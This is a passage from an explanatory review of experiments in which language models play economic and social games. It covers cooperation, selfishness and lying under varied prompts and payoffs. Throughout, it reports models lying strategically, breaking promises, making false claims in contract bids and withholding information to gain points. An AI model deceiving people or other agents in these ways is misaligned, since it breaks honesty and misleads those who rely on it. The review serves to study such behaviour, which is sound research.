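All of these models had the goal of scoring the most points. Olson and colleagues treat the choice of side as a measure of how willing a model is to act unethically, and they stress that every model defected at least some of the time. However, the choice also depends on which side a model expects to score better. The researchers set the rewards so that, by their calculation, defecting scored more points on average, to make up for its greater risk. On that basis, Gemini followed its goal, while Claude gave up points.

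The game results suggest otherwise, since Claude came first in the overall skill ranking and Gemini came second to last. Cooperating may have been the better strategy against these opponents, in which case we can't tell from Claude's choices whether it was being ethical or playing well. The differences between stories are easier to interpret, because the points don't explain why Gemma 3 27B always cooperated as an insurer but only 12 percent of the time as a police officer.

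The points did have some influence. When Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, most of the open models barely changed how often they defected, which is the right response because only the units had changed. Some models reacted more strongly when the researchers multiplied only the reward for catching a defector, which does change the incentives.

LieCraft also provides evidence that willingness to deceive is separate from skill at it. Claude rarely defected, but it was the most successful defector when it did. Olson and colleagues also tested open models that they had altered to make them less likely to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals but were worse at achieving their goals. If the same holds in Secret Hitler, making a model more willing to deceive when it plays a fascist would not necessarily make it more convincing.

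### Self-interest and Kant

Lu and colleagues described a preference to GPT-4o without naming any behaviour. They changed only the model's general instructions, not the games. One version described the model as purely self-interested, and the other as balancing self-interest against the Kantian rule of acting as one would want everybody to act. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o made each choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

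| Choice | Standard prompt | Self-interested | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97 | 66 | 99 |
| Returns cooperation | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Cooperates after a defection | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Hands over money in the trust game | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| Proposes an equal split | 96 | 85 | 100 |
| Accepts an unequal split | 92 | 95 | 52 |

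The drop in first-mover cooperation is the only large change towards selfish play. A selfish second mover would never return cooperation or hand back money, but GPT-4o did both nearly every time. It also cooperated with about a third of the first movers who had defected, up from 2 percent. Selfishness can't explain this, because the model lost between 5 and 20 points by cooperating. It may have misread the question, as it may also have misread the original instructions for human players.

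Lu and colleagues conclude that the prompts did not make GPT-4o properly sensitive to payoffs. That is true of the second mover, but the first mover's choices should be judged against what GPT-4o expected the second mover to do. With payoffs of T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, GPT-4o guessed on average that 64 percent of players would return cooperation and 49 percent would cooperate after a defection. By those guesses, the first mover can expect about 32 points from cooperating (0.64 × 45 + 0.36 × 10) and about 52 from defecting (0.49 × 90 + 0.51 × 15).

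By the same calculation, defecting was the selfish choice under three of the six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o cooperated 49, 52 and 54 percent of the time under those. Cooperating was the selfish choice under the other three, though only narrowly in one case, and GPT-4o cooperated 72, 72 and 98 percent of the time. With the standard prompt, it had cooperated as first mover 94 to 100 percent of the time under all six. The self-interest prompt seems to have made GPT-4o respond to payoffs in this one decision, but a fully selfish player would have always defected under the first three sets and always cooperated under the other three.

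The Kantian prompt changed little in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game, where GPT-4o already cooperated almost all the time. Its main effect was in the ultimatum game, where GPT-4o rejected many more unfair offers. The model still accepted every 60 to 40 split, but only 20 percent of 75 to 25 splits and 4 percent of 80 to 20 splits. With the standard prompt, it had accepted 96 percent of 80 to 20 splits.

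By Lu and colleagues' own account, a Kantian would not do this. If everybody turned down an 80 to 20 split, both players would get 10 points instead of 80 and 20, so a Kantian responder accepts. Self-interest also favours accepting, since 20 points is more than 10. GPT-4o did react to the instruction, but it seems to have applied an ordinary idea of fairness instead of the rule in the prompt.

Training worked better than prompting, but only partly. Lu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 400 examples of selfish choices, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The trained model never returned cooperation in that game, but it was less consistently selfish in others. It returned money in 55 percent of trust games, or in 9 percent when the prompt left out cues about the player's identity. It also refused every 85 to 15 split, although a selfish player would take the 15 points. The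 training appears to have taught it the selfish moves in one game better than the preference behind them.

### The guard and the prisoner

An older paper, *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), varied a goal and a character trait separately. Two copies of the same model talked to each other, one as a guard and the other as a prisoner, in a setting based on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played those roles. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard's personality was abusive, respectful or unspecified, and the prisoner's was rebellious, peaceful or unspecified. Two of the five models kept breaking the rules, for example by switching roles, so the main results come from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2.

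The prisoner's goal had a large effect on persuasion. With Llama 3, the prisoner got the extra hour in 65 percent of conversations but persuaded the guard to let it escape in only 3 percent. In 91 percent of the escape conversations, it never tried to persuade the guard. That could mean it ignored the goal, but a real prisoner would also have good reason not to mention an escape plan to a guard. In this experiment, however, the prisoner could do nothing except talk to the guard.

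The goal had almost no effect on hostility. Campedelli and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify toxic messages, and the share of toxic messages differed by less than 2 percentage points between the two goals. Compared with a guard with no specified personality, an abusive guard raised the share by about 25 points and a respectful guard lowered it by about 12. Some hostility appeared even when neither player had an assigned personality, so the roles of guard and prisoner were enough to produce it.

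Wanting more time in the yard gives a prisoner no clear reason to be more or less abusive than wanting to escape does, so this result shouldn't count as insensitivity to the goal. The word "abusive", on the other hand, describes how the guard should behave. It is no surprise that an instruction about hostility affected hostility more than an instruction about something else did.

### Naming the behaviour

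These experiments suggest that models more readily follow an instruction that names a behaviour than one that describes a preference and leaves them to work out the behaviour. "Greedy" matched an option on a menu, and "abusive" described how to write the next message. To act on a Kantian preference, GPT-4o had to compare what would happen if everybody made each choice, but it fell back on fairness.

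A plain label like "selfish" helps only if the game makes clear which move it describes. In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, players described as selfish often cooperated more than those described as cooperative, probably because the models connected the words to the wrong options.

Some results don't fit the pattern well. In Pal and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, the instruction "Maximize your own number of points" was enough to make GPT-4o defect almost every time, even though it doesn't specify a move. But GPT-4o cooperated under Lu and colleagues' standard prompt, which also advised it to maximise its points.

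The difficulty of working out the selfish move can't be the whole explanation either. A second mover only has to see that 90 is more than 45, while a first mover has to guess what someone else will do. Yet the self-interest prompt made GPT-4o play more selfishly as first mover, but not as second mover after its partner had cooperated. GPT-4o may have a stronger tendency to return cooperation than to offer it, in which case the prompt's effect depends on the strength of that tendency as well as on the wording of the instruction.

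The experiments also differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Lu and colleagues limited GPT-4o's responses to 20 characters, which made it hard for the model to work out what an abstract preference implied. Yadav and colleagues asked for reasoning in four of their five set-ups, though the type of reasoning made little reliable difference to how well the models matched their assigned characters. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost entirely selfishly in Lu and colleagues' games without extra instruction. Models like these might follow "care only about your own points" as easily as "defect".

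The dictator game would be a good test of this because the selfish choice is to keep everything, whatever anyone else does. One prompt could tell the model to keep all the money, another to be greedy, and a third to care only about its own earnings, each with and without reasoning before it answers. If the difficulty is in working out what behaviour the instruction implies, the third prompt should have the weakest effect without reasoning, and reasoning should bring its effect much closer to that of the others. If a model identifies the selfish choice in its reasoning but still gives money away, it has understood the instruction and something else has outweighed it.

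## Do models lie more when the payoffs reward lying?

Bauer's prompts for Secret Hitler gave some models a role that called for deception. Lying can also raise a player's payoff in games whose instructions never mention it, as long as the players can talk. In what economists call cheap talk, a player announces a move before the other player chooses. The announcement isn't binding and doesn't itself change the payoffs. A lie here is a message that contradicts the player's actual move.

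An announcement matters only if it changes what the other player does. Suppose a model plays matching pennies and wins 20 points if the choices match. It secretly chooses A and then announces a choice to the other player. If it truthfully announces A and the other player believes it, they choose B and the model gets nothing. If it falsely announces B and the other player believes it, they choose A and the model gets 20 points.

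A more suspicious opponent changes the calculation. Suppose the model chooses A and B equally often and tells the truth with probability h. An opponent who knows h will believe the message when h is above one half and assume the opposite when it is below. The model's average earnings are then

20 × (1 − max(h, 1 − h))

This peaks at 10 points when h is one half. Always lying earns 20 points against an opponent who believes the lies and nothing against one who expects them. A selfish player might therefore always lie or lie half the time, depending on what it believes about the opponent.

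### Eighteen models and a free message

Taylor and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses and planned tests, then had 18 models play this game. Each model was told to maximise its own points. It chose a move in secret and wrote a message in its own words, and then the other player chose a move.

Each model played 144 times in each of five conditions. A person and GPT-4o mini separately recorded which move each message claimed, and a second person judged the 846 of 12,960 messages on which they disagreed. Vague messages did not count as lies. Every model lied in at least some conditions.

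The table gives the number of models that lied significantly more in ordinary matching pennies than in each of the other conditions.

| Compared with | Why lying should be less common there | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs set to zero | Neither player can gain anything | 11 of 18 |
| A stag hunt | Both players do best by cooperating | 4 of 18 |
| The other player has already moved | The message comes too late to matter | 11 of 18 |
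| A reminder that "lying is morally wrong" | The prompt discourages it | 8 of 18 |

With 18 models, chance would produce about one such result per comparison, so these are real effects. The same 11 models responded to zero payoffs and to the order of moves, and they include every model that responded to the stag hunt or the reminder. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, both Llama models and both of OpenAI's open models are among the 11. The other seven, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, responded in none of the comparisons. Some of those seven rarely lied in matching pennies, so their rate of lying had little room to fall.

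Selfishness alone doesn't predict all of these results. When every payoff is zero, or when the other player has already moved, lying doesn't change a player's score, so a purely selfish player would have no reason to prefer the truth. The 11 models seem inclined to be honest, or at least to describe their own move correctly, unless a lie could earn points.

The comparison with zero payoffs is also an easy test of whether models respond to incentives, because a model can detect that a game made of zeros is unusual without working out who gains from what. Changing the order of moves is a more convincing test because the payoffs and almost all of the wording stay the same.

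The reminder eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied at a fairly high rate. In a follow-up test, Taylor and Bergen added a note to the prompt that the other player could see both players' payoffs, and Llama 3 70B lied much less in matching pennies. That makes some sense, since an opponent who knows the game is a pure contest has little reason to believe the message. It also shows that the original result depended heavily on the prompt not saying that the other player could see the payoffs.

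### The cooperative game

The stag hunt is the best test of whether models understood the payoffs, because its numbers look much like those of matching pennies but the incentives differ. Only four models passed it: Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B. (Taylor and Bergen's discussion mentions only one, but their results list four.)

They also corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run several tests. With two tests, the smaller p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference) must be below 0.025 and the larger one below 0.05. After this correction, they report an effect of payoffs in only four models, the same four that passed the stag hunt comparison. But in the comparison with zero payoffs, all 11 models had p-values below 0.001, well under both thresholds.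 They were probably counting only the models that passed both comparisons, so the correction doesn't undermine the result for zero payoffs.

Models told 310 lies in the stag hunt, in about 12 percent of trials. In 244 of them, the model claimed to have chosen A, which gives the highest payoff if both players choose it, but had actually chosen B, the safe move. In the other 66, the model claimed B but had chosen A, and 27 of those came from the smallest and most erratic model. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the more common lie is protective, because it encourages the other player to cooperate while keeping the model's own payoff safe if that player doesn't.

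That explains why a model would choose B, but not why it would lie about it. B is risk-free, so a model that chooses it gains nothing if its partner chooses A. The lie's only possible effect is to hurt a partner who believes it. Confusion between the two games' similar numbers would explain the lie better. Taylor and Bergen propose testing for this confusion with a series of games whose payoffs change gradually from those of a stag hunt to those of matching pennies.

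### Better reasoners lie more selectively

Taylor and Bergen also compared the increase in lying with scores on two reasoning tests, one about cause and effect and the other about working out who in a group is telling the truth. They measured the increase as lying in matching pennies minus lying in each of the three other games, which gave three correlations per test. Four of the six were significant, at between 0.53 and 0.59. (One of these has a printed p-value of 0.12, which must be a misprint for 0.012, given the size of the correlation and the sample of 17 models.) Models that reasoned better therefore tended to increase their lying more when it could raise their payoff.

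Two pairs of related models support this. Magistral Small is Mistral Small with extra training in reasoning, and Qwen3 30B comes in versions with and without such training. In both pairs, the reasoning model lied much more in matching pennies than its counterpart, and the gap in lying between that game and the others was larger. The Qwen reasoning model passed all four comparisons, while the other Qwen model passed none. Size mattered less, since Gemma 3 12B responded to the payoffs and the larger Gemma 3 27B did not.

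This is still weak evidence that reasoning itself causes selective lying. Reasoning models usually get more training of other kinds, and they may just be better at following the instruction to maximise their own points. They wrote longer chains of reasoning before they lied, but they did not consistently use more words such as "mislead" or "trick".

### Exaggerating by the right amount

Nobody seems to have run the gradual series of games that Taylor and Bergen proposed, but Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, increased the reward for lying in steps. They used a classic model of advice by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender knows a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number a. The receiver wants a to be as close as possible to ω. The sender wants it to be close to ω + b, where b is the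 sender's bias, and so loses

(a − ω − b)²

In this game, the sender lies about a fact rather than about its own move. If the true value ω is 0.50 and the sender's bias b is 0.12, the sender wants the receiver to pick 0.62, and should say 0.62 if the receiver believes whatever it hears. But a receiver who expects this will subtract 0.12, which gives the sender a reason to exaggerate further, so the receiver can't trust precise messages.

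In equilibrium, messages can only be vague. When the bias b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, meaning "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who knows that ω is 0.26 would like the response to be 0.38, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer the lower message and those with higher numbers prefer the higher one, so neither has a reason to lie. As the bias shrinks, more messages become possible.

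Hasani Balyani and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B play the sender and collected 12,000 messages. Nearly all were plain numbers. The last column of the table shows how far these numbers were above the truth on average when the true value was 0.5, as calculated from the researchers' fitted lines.

| Sender's bias | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Average exaggeration |
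|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.032 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.061 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.082 |

The models told the truth when they had no incentive to lie and exaggerated more as the bias grew. This is some of the clearest evidence that a prompted incentive can control how much a model misleads. However, a bare "0.62" might be a recommendation to pick 0.62 rather than a claim about ω, in which case it isn't a lie.

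Hasani Balyani and colleagues emphasise how informative the models' messages were. A receiver who knows the bias can largely correct for it and recover ω far more accurately than the equilibrium allows. People in similar experiments also reveal more than theory predicts. But a receiver who takes the number at face value ends up close to where the sender wants.

The researchers also found little difference between telling the models to maximise their payoff and telling them to be honest. However, they measured how much information the messages carried, which barely changes when a model adds the same amount to every number. A model that stopped exaggerating under the honesty prompt would therefore score about the same. The average exaggeration was between about 65 and 80 percent of the bias, so some replies must have been closer to the truth than the incentive favoured. Those replies could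 have come from the honesty prompt, but the published figures combine all the prompts.

Three of the models generally understood the game. When the researchers asked which number each side would prefer, Claude was right 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times and Gemini 10 times. Llama was right only once, so its exaggeration is harder to interpret.

### Promises that models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, looked at who benefits when a model breaks its word. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six one-shot games for three to five players. The researchers chose the announcements, covering every possible combination. They told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move.

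The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, but many of the assigned announcements were ones that no sensible player would keep. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a player who volunteers gets nothing, a player who leaves it to someone else gets $1, and everybody loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, a model that then volunteers counts as lying under the study's definition, even though it saves everyone $5.

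The breakdown by consequence is more useful. Each figure is the percentage of times the models broke a promise when doing so would have that consequence, assuming that the other players kept theirs.

| Effect of breaking the promise | Percentage taken |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without hurting the group | 72.9 |
| Helps the model but hurts the group | 38.4 |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7 |
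| Helps neither | 19.3 |

Models broke promises more often when they gained by it, and much more often when nobody else lost. But these cases come from different games, so the differences in how often models broke promises also reflect how easy each game was. Breaking a promise in the tragedy of the commons takes some arithmetic to find the best catch of fish, while in the bar game the model only chooses whether to go or stay home.

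Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for about 20,000 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models pursued payoffs without reflecting. The models may also not have treated the promises as their own, since someone else had written them. And because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, a model could have noticed the contradiction without mentioning it.

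### Promises that models did choose

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, used the same six games and let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five players made private plans, announced their moves in turn and then chose what to play.

How often a model lied depended heavily on the game, so no single rate describes how honest any of these models is. When all five players were copies of the same model, Claude never lied in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but it lied 61.9 percent of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent across games, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent.

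Their diner's dilemma shows why a high rate of lying doesn't prove that the payoffs caused it. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more enjoyment and pays $1.20 of the $6 added to the bill, a gain of $3.80 whatever the others order. But each diner ends up with only $2 if everyone orders the expensive dish, and $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

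GPT-5.2 lied in 96.7 percent of cases in this game and Llama in 98.4 percent, but they told opposite lies. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned $2. The Llama players announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one, earning $2.99. Selfishness can't explain Llama's lies, since each player gave up $3.80 by ordering the cheap dish and gained nothing by announcing the expensive one.

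Lying was profitable in groups that mixed different models. When a single Llama played with four copies of Claude, it averaged $0.02 per round, while each Claude averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claudes announced that they would, but the Claudes then ordered the expensive one.

In mixed groups, Claude and GPT-5.2 stopped lying within a few rounds. In the first round, both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one in about 90 percent of cases. Later they announced the expensive dish truthfully, while their orders and earnings stayed the same. Neither model was fooled by the lies, so they stopped telling them. This fits Taylor and Bergen's experiment, where models mostly told the truth when a lie could not help them. But five copies of GPT-5.2 playing together kept lying in at least 90 percent of cases for all ten rounds, even though they hardly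 trusted one another and earned no more than if they had been honest.

In the games with the most lying, more than 90 percent of the lies already appeared in the models' private plans. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking each model to write down what it would do and, separately, what it would tell the others, which suggests that the two answers could differ.

### When rivals stop talking

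In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the planned lying came from the models or from prompts of this kind. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could write to one another freely. The prompts gave the agents goals through a story, without a payoff table, and didn't mention deception or strategy. Each group's goals were aligned, competitive or mixed.

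Agents with aligned goals deceived more often than competitive agents, the opposite of what we would expect if incentives drove lying. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65 percent of their messages, compared with 21.65 percent for competitive agents and 19.31 percent in mixed groups.

The competitive agents did act on their goals. They hoarded resources and largely stopped talking, so they had fewer messages in which to deceive anyone. The gap between them and the aligned agents therefore depends on whether deception is counted per message or per opportunity. If, for illustration, aligned agents sent one message every round and competitive agents sent one every second round, the aligned agents would deceive in about 29 percent of rounds and the competitive agents in about 11 percent, a much wider gap than the one per message. Shi and colleagues measured a gap of 0.65 standard deviations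 per message and 2.22 per opportunity.

The competitive agents' silence explains why the gap is wider per opportunity, but it doesn't directly explain why aligned agents also deceived more per message. Competitive agents may have kept quiet when they would otherwise have lied, leaving mostly harmless messages. Another possibility is that aligned agents made commitments they could not keep. Invented claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down, and only about 19 percent of the aligned agents' deceptive rounds were premeditated, compared with 80 percent for competitive agents.

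Even this planned deception mostly consisted of withholding information. Between 61 and 93 percent of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, so they count as honest under the definition of a lie used here. An evaluator who counted only false messages would conclude that competition had made GPT-5.4 more truthful, when it had made the model more secretive. The experiment used only one model, so others may respond to competition differently.

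### Sales pitches

An agent that has to persuade a customer can't stay silent. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who checked the bids against the profiles.

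When the prompt did not mention deception, between 84 and 94 percent of single bids contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to between 90 and 98 percent, but the average number of false claims per bid, already above three, rose by only 0.1 to 0.3. Permission did not clearly help the bidders win, and in longer exchanges bidders with permission usually won less often.

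Lying was common when it could win a contract, but these figures don't show that the contract caused it. Taylor and Bergen included a game with zero payoffs, whereas Ying and colleagues had no equivalent comparison in which the bidders had nothing to gain. Models also invent facts when they have no motive to mislead, and a detailed proposal gives them many chances to invent some. Asking the same models to describe the same profiles to a colleague would show how many of the false claims depended on competition.

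Ying and colleagues come closer to testing incentives by letting a bidder review a session and rewrite its strategy. With deception permitted, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent after one revision, and its bids became more deceptive. The bidder had evidence of what worked, so this looks like a response to reward. But the revision could also have improved its bids in honest ways, and we can't tell from the win rate alone how much of the gain came from deception.

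### Permission and punishment

Two other experiments from 2026 kept the basic payoffs and changed the rules around them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) had 20 GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armies, raid their neighbours and draw on a shared environment that could run out. The prompt falsely suggested that green energy would restore the environment. In some runs, each agent could tell its neighbours whom it planned to attack next.

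Agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. With permission they made more, mainly bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals. In this study, a declaration counted as false if it didn't match the agent's action on the next turn. Some false declarations could be changes of plan, for example if an agent planned to attack a weak neighbour but then found that the neighbour had armed itself. That wouldn't explain, though, why permission made false declarations more common.

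Bhandary and colleagues found that, without any record of past honesty, the share of agents that survived rose from 26 to 40 percent when the prompt allowed lying, and the share of the environment left at the end rose from 40 to 46 percent. Agents lied less when they could see how much of the shared environment remained. This information made the risk of losing everything more visible but didn't change any payoff.

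*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a public goods game with five players, each of whom received 20 tokens per round. Every token put into the common pot returned 0.32 to each player, so contributing all 20 left a player 13.6 tokens worse off than contributing nothing. The players could promise contributions in advance. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent.

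Selfish play and lying did not always go together. Grok 3 contributed in only 16 percent of cases when left alone, but it rarely broke a promise. Qwen Plus contributed nothing when the players couldn't communicate. With public messages it contributed more, but it broke its promises 33.5 percent of the time.

The researchers then added a manager who could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target. A manager who spent all 10 on one player could take away 30 tokens, more than twice what that player saved by contributing nothing. Grok began to contribute every time. Qwen contributed in 56 to 76 percent of cases, up from zero, but still broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises.

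Seyedin and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that governance can change what agents do but not whether they lie about it. The manager could see who had contributed little, and punishing those players gave Qwen a reason to contribute more but no separate reason to keep its promises. A player who promised nothing and gave nothing could expect the same treatment as one who promised 15 tokens and gave nothing. Penalizing broken promises directly would be a fairer test.

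Making the punishment anonymous led most of the models to break more promises, though the increase was sometimes small. GPT-4o went from breaking none to breaking 2.4 percent. DeepSeek V3 was the exception and stayed honest.

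## Why do models respond too little or too much?

GPT-4o broke almost no promises in the public goods game with a manager, and it cooperated nearly every time in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, whatever the payoffs. A common explanation for such behaviour is training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between its replies. If people prefer helpful and fair replies, the finished assistant may choose the fair action even when the prompt offers more points for another.

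In that case, assistants should cooperate more than the base models they came from. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models at three stages of training. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which players contributed in the public goods game when they could see up to 40 past rounds. The column headings show how much each player got back from every unit in the pot.

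| Stage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 59 | 57 | 57 |
| After training on example answers | 43 | 39 | 35 | 34 |
| After training on preferences or rewards | 42 | 39 | 36 | 31 |

The base models contributed most and changed their contributions least as contributing became more expensive. They were also the most cooperative in the other five games with two options. This counts against the simple version of the training explanation, but the base models may have been choosing at random rather than being kinder. A model that chose at random would cooperate half the time whatever the payoffs, and in one version of the prisoner's dilemma the base models cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time at every payoff level. The later training may have taught the models to follow the game at all.

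Preference training may still make models somewhat more cooperative in single decisions. In a one-shot public goods game, models with preference training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than models trained only on example answers. The difference disappeared in repeated play.

Fairness also can't explain contributions that help nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. When p was zero, contributing reduced a player's savings and protected no one, yet four of the five models still contributed. Two models playing with scripted partners also kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

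The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but it didn't tell the players what their own goal was. Neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but telling players that only their own cash mattered did for most models. These models had apparently assumed that their goal was to reach the target, which is different from ignoring an assigned incentive. But even with the selfish goal in the prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk.

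### Four hundred worked examples

Whatever the origin of GPT-4o's cooperation, the 400 examples that Lu and colleagues used to train their selfish version were enough to change it. Each one worked through the calculation for a different set of payoffs and ended with the best choices. The calculation assumed that 28 percent of players return cooperation and 11 percent cooperate after a defection, as in the human experiment. With T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34, a selfish first mover can expect:

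- Cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2
- Defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

The answer for this example was therefore to cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover. The trained model gave the same answer in all six prisoner's dilemmas in the test. Defecting as second mover was right, but given the model's own predictions about other players, it should also have defected as first mover in all six games. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, those predictions gave it an expected payoff of about 28 points for cooperating as first mover and about 50 for defecting. Even with the predictions in the training examples, cooperating as first mover was best in only one of the six games.

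Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples was the cause. They had mostly kept games in which a selfish player would choose differently from other types of player, and in many of those the selfish first mover cooperates. The model seems to have learned the most common answer instead of learning to calculate it from the payoffs. In this game, its fixed response changed, but it was as insensitive to payoffs as before. If the test kept the original 20-character limit, the model also had no room to write out the calculation.

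In the trust game, the trained model responded to the payoffs in the wrong direction. It returned money 66 to 82 percent of the time when keeping everything paid 90, but only 24 to 40 percent when keeping everything paid 80.

The version trained on moral choices, with equal weight on self-interest and the Kantian rule, did somewhat better. It always returned cooperation except when R was 45, where the rate fell to 32 percent. The Kantian rule gives a reason to defect at 45, because if everyone cooperated first and defected second, each player would average (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 points over the two roles. At R = 55 the full formula still favours defecting, given the model's own estimates, but the model cooperated every time.

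The fitted guilt weight fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the selfish version and 0.44 in the moral one, though the examples for both assumed no guilt. We can't tell from these results whether earlier training made GPT-4o cooperative.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Training a model to reason at length may make it more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Players could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. The table gives the average contribution and how often a player contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

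| Model | Average contribution | 5 tokens or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 on average. Every reasoning model (the lower five rows) contributed less than every ordinary one. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The high-effort version of o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each.

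The prompts did not tell the players to maximise their own tokens, so the experiment shows which goal a model adopts when nobody assigns one. In a full group of seven, a player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token contributed, so o1-mini played roughly as a selfish player should. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier to 1.2 and then 2.5, Llama's contribution stayed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens, although a player loses less of each contributed token at the higher multiplier. o1-mini contributed 4.0 tokens at the lower multiplier and 1.4 at the higher one.

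Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the game as a community project. Llama's average barely changed, at 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini still contributed less than Llama. They conclude that the wording did not significantly change the models' behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong for o1-mini, whose share of very low contributions fell from 69 to 46 percent, though this was a single run. The new prompt also changed more than the story, because it asked players to consider what was best "for yourself and potentially for the community's overall success".

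Later results support the narrower claim that reasoning models follow payoffs more closely. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played almost entirely selfishly in Lu and colleagues' one-shot games, but GPT-5.2 cooperated readily with people in a repeated game where cooperation could increase its payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is the best move for a selfish player, all three cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not.

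The most direct comparison uses the same model with and without written reasoning. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) told models to maximise their own payoff over many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3-70B cooperated in all 50 rounds when it had to answer in one word, but defected almost every time when asked to think step by step. Two Qwen models also defected more when asked to reason, though less consistently.

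Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the cooperation as a failure because mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round. But both players were copies of Llama, and each earned 3 points per round when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. With reasoning, the model played closer to that equilibrium and earned about two thirds fewer points.

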